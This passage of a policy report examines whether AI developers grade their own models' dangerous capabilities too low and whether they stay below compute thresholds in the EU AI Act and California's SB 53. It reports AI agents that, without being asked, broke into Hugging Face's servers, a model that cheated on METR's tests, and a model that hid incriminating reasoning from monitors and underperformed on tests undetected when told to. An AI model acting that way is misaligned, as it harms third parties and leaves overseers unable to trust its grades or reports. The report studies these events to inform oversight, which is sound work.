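The critics have a stronger case on the second condition because it contains neither phrase. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they improvised methods such as reading stolen data from images made by a public screenshot service.

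OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, because the definition leaves "hardened" undefined and the agents used passwords and access keys that people had left exposed on the internet. It could also argue that the framework grades individual models, while the attack shows what a large group of agents could do, since the agents shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a human attacker could also run many copies of one model.

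The unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in. One GPT-5.6 agent reproduced an attack that another agent had already carried out, but it failed to gain broader access. The break-in is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol's grade was too low. It is better evidence about the research model. OpenAI never intended to release that model, but its framework would still have required safeguards during development if the model was Critical.

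OpenAI also had a warning before it published GPT-5.6 Sol's grade. On 5 July, its staff discovered that agents in a hacking test had used a previously unknown flaw to take control of an internal software service. OpenAI reported the flaw to the service's developer the next day. One flaw in one product would not satisfy the first condition, but it was a reason to look harder at what the models could do. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' message board at the time. Its account doesn't establish whether the people grading GPT-5.6 Sol knew about the episode.

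On 7 August, OpenAI repeated that its "previous models", including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been assessed at High. It did not say whether these included the research model. By then it had locked away the research model's weights and stopped training and running it, measures at least as strict as a Critical grade would require. Grading a model that nobody could use had little practical value. But OpenAI also had a reason to avoid the question, since a Critical grade would have implied that the model had needed stronger safeguards before the break-in.

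### Astra and the cost of a Critical grade

OpenAI acted much faster with Astra. On the evening of 6 August, it concluded from several days of test results that it could not rule out Critical, and it announced this the next day. Its safeguards weren't ready, so it paused the work on Astra that did not meet the stricter security requirements. A developer that held back high grades until its safeguards were ready would have delayed the announcement.

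OpenAI confirmed the Critical grade on 1 September, after Astra showed capabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked. Astra built a complete attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired the one test it had assigned to the Critical level in July and relied instead on newer benchmarks and expert-led assessments. The new assessments led to the higher grade, although replacing a test when a model is near the line could be a way to avoid it.

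The grade slowed OpenAI down and cost it money, though it's hard to say how much. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk. But a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training followed the Hugging Face break-in, not the Astra assessment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both events. The company estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored models, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

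OpenAI also stood to gain from the publicity around the grade, since Fortune (2026) reports that the company regarded sales of cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. At launch, however, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers full access to the model's cyber abilities, which limited what it could sell.

The break-in had probably also made it riskier for OpenAI to be caught grading a model too low. OpenAI first announced Astra 17 days after admitting that its models had attacked Hugging Face, while outside investigators were studying the company's records. If OpenAI had graded Astra below Critical and the model had then attacked somebody, OpenAI's reputation would have suffered much more than it would have before the break-in. Astra was also better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, so we can't tell from its higher grade whether the scrutiny made OpenAI more cautious.

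### Other cases of grading high

Anthropic was under no comparable pressure in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In April 2026, it limited its Mythos model to selected organisations for defensive security work. A developer gives up sales when it restricts a flagship model, although in both cases Anthropic also drew attention to how capable its model was.

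OpenAI's biology grades are a less conspicuous example. Models sometimes refuse to answer questions about dangerous biology, which would lower their scores, but OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, two updated GPT-5.6 models passed one of its High tests after this adjustment. The better of them scored about 83 percent, 3 points above the threshold. A developer trying to grade its models low would not adjust scores upward so close to the threshold.

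OpenAI also graded one of those models, GPT-5.6 Luna, High for cybersecurity although it scored below the High mark on CVE-Bench, according to the company's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026). Under the rule OpenAI had described in February, a model needed to pass all three tests to be graded High. OpenAI may have become more cautious since then. But it had also already built the safeguards, so it had less reason to avoid another High grade, much as charities that had already filed the long tax form had less reason to avoid filing it again.

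The biology scores don't show models clustering just below Critical either. Astra scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600 on a test of predicting how well altered viruses would assemble. It fell much further short on two newer tests, scoring 0.40 against a mark of 0.60 on one and at most 0.45 against 0.75 on the other. OpenAI set these marks itself and calls them preliminary, though it consulted 14 outside experts.

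OpenAI skipped the virus test for the August models, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had come closest to Critical on it. A model had to pass at least two of the three Critical tests to get that grade, and the August models had already failed two. The virus test could not have changed their grade, but it would have shown how close they were to Critical.

### Is AI self-improvement graded too low?

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is ability equal to that of a "performant mid-career research engineer". In February 2026, it said two tests let it rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex. In one, the model had to reproduce real changes to OpenAI's code. In the other, it had to diagnose 20 problems, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day.

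OpenAI replaced both tests when it launched GPT-5.6 in July. Models were getting close to the maximum score on the first, and a review had found that some problems on the second could not be solved under the test conditions. These are good reasons to replace the tests, but they also cast doubt on the February grade. Faults in the second test partly explain the low scores on it, and high scores on the first would be expected if models were approaching the threshold.

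The new set has five tests, including fixing 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research and training a small language model as quickly as possible. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on both. OpenAI justified the grade by pointing to the model's limits. For example, it failed to fix many of the hardest bugs, and training a small model did not show that it could run a frontier-scale project. OpenAI names the score that would suggest a model had crossed the line for biology, but its explanation of the self-improvement grade gives no such score, so outsiders can't easily tell how close the model was.

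In August, OpenAI gave the updated GPT-5.6 Sol the same grade as the July version without rerunning the tests, because the two performed similarly in other areas. That is reasonable for a small update, but any error in the July grade would carry over.

METR's evaluation doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was close to High. METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, but the model cheated so often that METR did not consider the result reliable. From other evidence, METR judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but that is a much higher bar than the High threshold of being as useful as a mid-career engineer.

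OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. These claims are consistent with a grade below High, because an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, who would presumably finish most tasks of that length.

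OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000 a year, which could pay for an experienced engineer. But the list price overstates what the computing costs OpenAI, some of the spending may be wasteful, and an assistant can be as valuable as an engineer without being able to do the whole job. The figure also describes the autumn, when OpenAI had moved on to its GPT-6 models, so it can't show that GPT-5.6's grade was too low. It is a reason to examine the self-improvement grades of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 especially closely.

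Anthropic has had similar difficulty. In February 2026 it admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed its automated-research threshold had become too subjective, which suggests that the problem is partly that this capability is hard to measure. Still, subjective grading gives any developer more room to choose the convenient answer, and a high grade for self-improvement could slow the work that developers hope will put them ahead of competitors.

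### Judging whether the safeguards are good enough

OpenAI has routinely graded its flagship models High for biology since 2025 and for cybersecurity since February 2026. It now has little discretion over whether to give them that grade in these two areas. It can release a High model if it decides that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so much of its discretion now lies in that decision. The line below High still matters for self-improvement, and the line between High and Critical matters for biology.

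Astra shows how much depends on this second judgement. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in one statement that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but there was no published score at which the safeguards would become sufficient. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

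1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and a serious attack usually needs many successful steps. OpenAI also has other protections, including programs that monitor the model and can stop it. An outsider therefore can't judge whether the safeguards are adequate from the refusal rate alone, and would need to know how well all the layers work together.

Some of OpenAI's results make that judgement harder. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, did so in 56 percent of trials. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better at hiding incriminating information from monitors that read its written reasoning, and that it could deliberately underperform on tests undetected when told to. If a model ever did this without being told to, it could undermine future capability grades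 as well as safeguards. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures in its tests did not establish that the model would be reliable elsewhere.

*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a critical essay on the Alignment Forum, objects that OpenAI certifies its own safeguards. It also points out that the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model only until it has "specified" adequate safeguards and security controls. Taken literally, this requirement would let OpenAI resume work once it had written down what the safeguards should be. OpenAI went further with Astra and paused work until the new controls were in place.

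The essay also notes that OpenAI vouched for GPT-5.6's public-release safeguards on 20 July, a day before revealing that it had switched off its deployment safeguards for the internal test in which agents broke into Hugging Face. Switching them off doesn't show that the safeguards were poor, because a developer has to remove some protections to measure a model's full ability. But a favourable judgement about safeguards applies only where the developer uses them.

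## Do developers stay below numerical legal thresholds?

Nobody has shown that an AI developer kept a model just below a numerical legal threshold, but the public data are too imprecise to rule it out. A numerical threshold, such as an amount of training computation or annual company revenue, leaves a developer less room for interpretation than a capability threshold such as "High", but the developer also knows exactly what number to stay below.

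### What changes at each line

| Line | Law | What begins above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations of training compute | EU AI Act | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| 10^26 operations | California's SB 53 | The company becomes a frontier developer. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys such a model, and report critical safety incidents |
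| $500 million in annual revenue, for a company already above 10^26 | California's SB 53 | The company becomes a "large" developer. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can fine it |

Developers do their own counting for all three thresholds. In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that compute rules have relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to verify them.

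Revenue is easier to check because companies keep accounts for investors and tax authorities. The best-known developers earn far more than $500 million, so that threshold matters mainly to well-funded start-ups. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations costs around $100 million, which a start-up could raise from investors. SB 53 counts revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliated companies. A start-up close to the threshold could therefore stay below it for another year by moving a contract from December to January, much as Delhi traders moved sales past the end of the tax year. There is no public evidence that any AI company has done this.

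### How a small design choice changes the legal class

For language models, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A developer with a model of 100 billion parameters might consider two sizes of training set:

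16 trillion tokens: 6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^24

17 trillion tokens: 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25

The larger set puts the model above the EU line. The developer could get back under it by cutting its compute by only about 2 percent, which is also the typical size of the adjustments taxpayers make at tax thresholds.

The cut would hardly affect the model's performance. Pistillo and Villalobos use a formula in which a model's prediction error falls with the 0.15 power of its training compute. Dropping the whole extra trillion tokens would raise the error by

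(10.2 / 9.6)^0.15 − 1 ≈ 0.9 percent

They treat 2 percent as the smallest change that researchers can reliably detect. A developer already close to the line therefore gives up very little by staying below it, but one planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have to give up two-thirds of its compute.

The total also depends on which compute is counted. The EU counts all compute used to enhance a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and generating artificial training data. The developer with 16 trillion tokens would have 4 × 10^23 operations left for these steps, about 4 percent of the original run. California likewise counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer applies later.

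A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips achieved. If 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second run for 30 days, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 at 40 percent of top speed and 9.85 × 10^24 at 38 percent. That difference of two percentage points would change the model's legal class, whether it came from an honest error or a convenient assumption.

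### Is there a pile of models below the line?

The best public data come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Its list from about mid-2025 has 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 operations, with numerical estimates for 25 of them.

| Estimated training compute | Models |
|---|---|
| 1.0–1.2 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 1.6–2.5 × 10^25 | 7 |
| 3.0–3.8 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 5.0–6.4 × 10^25 | 4 |
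| Above 10^26 | 2 |

Six models are just above the EU line, where a developer avoiding the rules would not want to be. One of them, Inflection AI's Inflection-2.5, is there because of an assumption by Epoch AI. Inflection AI said the model had used 40 percent of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperformed its predecessor, for which Inflection AI had reported 10^25.

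No comparable list exists for models below 10^25. Epoch AI was looking for models above that threshold and mentions those below it mainly as reference points, such as Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10^24. It also named 22 models that were probably below the threshold. Its wider database favours models that are well known, expensive or unusually capable. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, warn that the database therefore misses more models the further they are below the frontier. These gaps could hide a cluster of models below the threshold.

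Errors in the estimates are a bigger problem. Epoch AI labels its database entries "confident" if it expects them to be within a factor of three of the truth, "likely" if within a factor of ten, and "speculative" if within a factor of thirty. When a company publishes too little about a language model, Epoch AI often infers its compute from its test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, although the model's actual compute is below it.

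Errors of this size would hide a spike just below the line. Suppose 20 developers each trained a model with exactly 9.8 × 10^24 operations to stay below it. If the errors averaged a factor of 2.2 and followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, only about one of the 20 estimates would fall between 9 and 10 × 10^24. About ten would fall above the line, and the histogram would look smooth.

Some estimates are much more precise because the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data. But the developer has a reason to misstate those figures, so estimates based on them can't reveal a false report. A developer that wanted to hide whether it had crossed the threshold could also withhold the figures.

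The timing also limits what the list can show. The EU's duties for these models began in August 2025, after Epoch AI had compiled most of the list. Developers had known about the 10^25 threshold since the EU agreed on the law in December 2023, so some may have planned around it, but the list is more useful as a record of how models were distributed before the duties applied. A researcher could compare it with models trained since then, if the newer estimates were good enough.

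The two models above the 10^26 threshold were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The closest numerical estimate below it was 6.4 × 10^25, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That gap provides little evidence about California's law, which took effect in 2026.

An earlier American rule, an executive order of October 2023, used the same number. It required developers to report models that used more than 10^26 operations, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above the line at the end of 2024, while Kumar and Manning counted two in April 2025. xAI released Grok-3 only a month after the revocation, so it must have done most of the training while the order was in force. The higher count in April therefore doesn't show that developers waited for the rule to be revoked.

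### Ways to get more capability from less training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that could let a developer build a more capable model without crossing a compute line.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Does the EU count the extra compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model that is below the line | None claimed; the hope is that the extra training won't count | Probably |
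| Reusing an existing model to train a new one | Up to about 10-fold | Unclear |
| Adding untrained parts to a trained model | 20–76 percent | Probably, but the saving remains |
| Using more compute for each answer | About 100-fold, for 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer | No |

The most common form of reuse is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". If a teacher with 400 billion parameters generated a trillion tokens of training data, this would take about 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 operations, or 8 percent of the EU threshold. The EU counts these operations towards the student's total, but the AI Act does not specify whether some of the teacher's own training, which may have used far more, should count too.

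A developer might therefore train a teacher model above the threshold, keep it in-house and sell only a student model below it. The developer might still be regulated. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns that the AI Act may cover models a company never releases. In California, training the teacher is enough to make the company a frontier developer, although releasing the student might not require a transparency report.

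Using more compute on each answer, for example by keeping the best of many attempts, is harder for regulators to address. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the compute thresholds in the EU and the former American order did not account for it at all. Because the technique makes every answer more expensive, it suits a few difficult tasks better than a chatbot with millions of users.

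All four techniques exist, and developers routinely use some of them, but nobody has documented a developer choosing one in order to stay below a legal threshold. Companies distil models because small ones are cheaper to run. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably used less than 10^25 operations, but OpenAI had an obvious business reason to make them small, and it also sold larger versions that were probably above the threshold.

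Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call one possible strategy "FLOP-gaming", after the abbreviation for floating-point operations, the usual unit of compute. They suggest, for example, that a developer could spread training across many devices and then plausibly claim not to know the total. They acknowledge that little had been documented about companies avoiding the AI Act in such ways, so they rely largely on examples from other industries. Chrysler designed a small car in 2001 to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. Comparable evidence about an AI developer might be a training plan that shrank from 1.02 to 0.98 × 10^25 operations after a meeting with lawyers.

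### Contesting a classification in the EU

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that does not pose systemic risk. It must submit its arguments with its notification. If the Commission rejects them, the model keeps its systemic-risk status. The burden of proof is on the provider, as it is under precautionary classification, but here the Commission, rather than the developer, makes the final decision.

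The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. A developer therefore gains less by stopping at 9.9 × 10^24, although the Commission would first have to notice the model. The provider of a designated model can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

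### Deciding that a system is not high-risk

The AI Act gives providers more discretion over another category, high-risk systems. AI systems for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, are high-risk by default, but a provider can conclude that its system is not, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that puts job applications into a standard format might qualify for this exemption, but not if it profiles the applicants.

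The provider can make this decision without prior approval, but it must document its reasoning and show it to the authorities if they ask. The 2024 text of the Act also requires it to register the system in an EU database. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide to eight main changes that the EU made in July 2026, lists no change to this requirement. Registration would give researchers a record of cases that the regulated party placed below the line, which they lack for AI incidents.

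There is little to examine yet, because the amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. The new dates also act as thresholds, because a provider that puts a hiring system on the market in November 2027 generally avoids the duties unless it substantially modifies the system later. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that compliance can cost up to 400,000 euros per system, so some providers may hurry to launch before the deadline.

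The amendments also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which can make AI in a regulated product high-risk. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the test is whether the system's intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems meant only for convenience or efficiency no longer count. In a lift, software that chooses where the empty car should wait would probably be exempt, while software that detects a person in the doorway would not. Orrick notes that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, which limits what a provider might gain by describing a borderline system as a convenience.

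### Why lawmakers use compute anyway

Developers know roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips. The EU relies on this when it requires notification as soon as a provider learns that a model will exceed the compute threshold. Nobody can test a model's dangerous abilities before training starts.

Compute is also harder to dispute than ability. Two auditors with the same training records should get almost the same total, and any disagreement would be about what to include. But OpenAI and its critics could read the same documents about GPT-5.3-Codex and disagree about whether it needed extra safeguards. Large training runs also leave evidence outside the developer's files, such as electricity use and cloud-computing bills.

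These advantages don't make compute a good measure of danger. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to replace the measure as well as update the number. Ansari considers compute useful for identifying models that need a closer look, but insufficient on its own. A mistake does less harm if a high figure only leads to further tests than if the figure alone decides the outcome.

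A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. They also examine a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far, which would cover a steadier number, about 14 to 16 new models a year.

A threshold that moved with the size of competitors' models would be harder to stay just below, because a developer can't be sure how large their next models will be. German firms faced similar uncertainty about audit classes, and they did not bunch just below the cutoffs. But a developer would no longer know before training whether its model would be covered, and knowing this in advance is one of the main reasons to base a threshold on compute.

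## What makes self-grading more reliable?

A clear threshold leaves less to argue about, but someone still has to check the figure a company reports. The best evidence on how to check it comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on AI developers, so the case for most other remedies rests on theory and experience with taxes and data breaches.

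### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and sends the readings to the state regulator. The regulator can strip a dishonest auditor of its licence, but the factory chooses and pays the auditor. Factories reported paying about $480 on average for an audit that would have cost about $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

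Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. About half the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
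- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also back-checked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates (soot and dust), the auditors had reported 73 percent of these factories at 75 to 100 percent of the legal limit, and only 7 percent above it. The engineers found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

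The auditors' reports alone couldn't show why so many readings were just below the limit. Factories might have cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set a limit that most of them could narrowly meet. The back-checks ruled out both explanations, because the true readings didn't cluster just below the limit. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because it was cheaper to invent a reading just under the limit than to take a real one.

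Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of all readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, since 39 percent of particulate reports were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories covered by the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

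The factories under the new system also polluted less. Their average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower, or 0.11 to 0.14 lower if the most extreme readings get less weight. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. More honest reports made factories clean up mainly where they expected the regulator to act. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

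Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits. They warn that the effects could fade over time, for example if the engineers doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

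### Could AI evaluators work the same way?

AI developers have similar power over the outsiders who evaluate them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to confidential information through contracts negotiated case by case, and can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome finding might not get access to the next model. Paying evaluators centrally would not fix this, because they would still need the developer's permission. After the Hugging Face break-in, the outside investigators accepted limits on what they could examine. A law could remove this dependence by giving approved evaluators a right of access, as the EU's AI Office can already do when it appoints experts.

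Choosing evaluators at random would be harder than choosing auditors was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were working in the first year. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous biology or hacking skills, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. A public body could, for example, assign an evaluator to a developer for three years and then appoint a different one.

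Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Waiting periods would further limit an already small supply of experts. Brundage ran policy research at OpenAI before he led an institute that promotes auditing, and many of his co-authors work for groups that evaluate AI models and would probably get more work if audits became standard. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but the proposals rely on analogies with other industries rather than on trials with AI developers.

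They also want somebody to explore alternatives to having the developer pay. Some evidence from outside India suggests that who pays matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Back-checks would be easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model and a second team can run the same test on it with the same settings, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day. The second team could check whether the model really scored 58, and a regulator could pay evaluators a bonus for accurate scores. Neither measure would settle whether the model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a weapon, since two careful experts could disagree about that.

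An audit may also miss deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest. They describe the lowest level as the best of current practice and consider the top two not yet feasible. Illinois already requires annual independent audits, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026). How much these audits make developers' grades more reliable will probably depend on who chooses the auditors and what the auditors can see.

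### Making an honest report cheaper than a false one

Suppose a company has caused an incident. If it reports the incident, it pays a certain charge, r. If it hides the incident, it pays a larger penalty, s, but only if somebody finds out, which happens with probability p. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that a company that is indifferent to risk will report when

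r ≤ p × s

If the penalty for hiding an incident is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 0.2, hiding it costs a company $200,000 on average, so the company will report the incident if reporting costs no more than that.

A low charge makes incidents cheaper to cause. Kaplow and Shavell avoid this problem by setting the charge equal to the expected penalty, here $200,000. The company then has the same reason to prevent incidents as before, and the regulator has fewer companies to inspect. Suppose that 40 of 100 companies have had an incident and the regulator inspects a fifth of the companies that report nothing. It makes 20 inspections if nobody reports and 12 if all 40 do, and a company that stays silent faces the same one-in-five chance of inspection in both cases.

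A second version of the model covers companies that report a less serious incident than the one they had, which is closer to grading just below a line. The regulator has to check low reports often enough that understating doesn't pay:

chance of a check = (highest charge − charge for the reported incident) / (maximum penalty − charge for the reported incident)

With a maximum penalty of $1 million, the results might be:

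| What the company reports | Charge | Chance of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 20% |
| A minor incident | $50,000 | 15.8% |
| A serious incident | $200,000 | 0% |

A company that reported a serious incident as minor would pay $50,000 and have a 15.8 percent chance of losing another $950,000. Its average cost would be $200,000, the same as for an honest report.

The US health department investigates every large data breach and almost none of the small ones. Hospitals therefore have little reason to fear that anyone will check a low count of people affected. Large breaches still deserve investigation for other reasons, such as fixing weak security.

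California charges no fee for reporting an AI incident, so the burden of reporting, r, consists mainly of public criticism, lawsuits and the work of answering investigators. Lawmakers can reduce r by keeping reports confidential, as California does, or by promising a smaller penalty to a developer that promptly reports its own violation. Safeguards are a large part of the cost of an honest capability grade, but lawmakers can't sensibly waive them for a dangerous model. If those safeguards cost $10 million and the chance of detection is 0.2, the penalty would have to be at least $50 million to deter a false grade, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

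The model assumes that companies know what they did. A developer may honestly doubt whether an incident qualifies, and a severe penalty for a wrong answer would push it to report nearly everything. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that lower penalties may be better when inspectors make mistakes and people dislike risk.

### Re-grading at random

A regulator could apply the same idea to capability grades by having outsiders re-grade a random sample of the models that developers placed below a line. Developers would have to commit to their grades before learning which models were in the sample. If the regulator sampled a fifth of the models, a developer that deliberately graded one model a year too low would have a 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67 percent chance of having at least one of them re-graded within five years. The chance of detection would be lower, because the outsiders might still agree with a false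 grade. Because there are so few frontier models, a regulator might prefer to re-examine every grade that came close to a line, if it had enough expert time and computing.

For incidents, the regulator would need a record of the events that developers decided not to report. LaRoche points out that the state laws require incident reports but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a developer must keep. American health-privacy law and the GDPR already make organisations keep records of breaches they don't report, so a similar duty for AI developers would not be unusual. A developer could still leave an event out of the record, but an inspector could compare the record with alerts from the developer's monitoring systems.

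*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) uses a computer simulation with invented parameters to illustrate how random checks could help. The simulated firms learned by trial and error which strategies worked best. When the rules became clearer and easier for a computer to apply, the share of firms just inside the legal line rose from 37 to 41 percent. Randomising the audits and adding checks for actual harm reduced that share by about 3 percentage points without increasing the expected number of audits. The simulation shows that clear rules could encourage firms to bunch just inside the line, but not how large the effect would be among real companies.

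### A lower bar for reporting

Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report more kinds of incident but do less work for each one. These would include the theft of a model or a loss of control even when nobody is hurt, unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security measures. They would keep narrow definitions for duties that demand a lot of work. They argue that a law shouldn't require developers to determine whether a model was deceptive, or whether an event shows greater catastrophic risk, before the first report, because developers often can't tell without an investigation.

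Under this proposal, a developer could send a simple notice in an emergency and add the details later, and could report less urgent events periodically. Officials could demand more information and change the list of reportable events as they learned which ones mattered. A developer would then have less to gain from grading an incident low, since reporting it would mean filling out a short form rather than facing a full investigation. But developers might still worry that an honest notice would lead to an investigation.

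OpenAI has also asked California to lower the threshold, though not as far. In August 2026 it proposed extending SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, The Next Web reports. It wanted developers to monitor for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, whose chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure 18 days earlier. It would not obviously cover an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring. The proposal is evidence that OpenAI was willing to accept a stricter law, but OpenAI also suggested where to set the new threshold.

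A lower reporting threshold produces more reports, and someone has to sort them. If officials received a thousand notices about agents opening forbidden web pages, they might overlook one about an agent that falsified its logs. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, lists how to sort incident information among the main choices California faces in implementing SB 53. It also calls for a stronger system of evaluators and for enough reporting of serious incidents to the government.

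Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a developer isn't punished for finding its own problems. That would encourage candour, but a regulator couldn't compare an anonymous report with a particular developer's records. As a compromise, a trusted body could hold the names and release them only to the people doing random checks.

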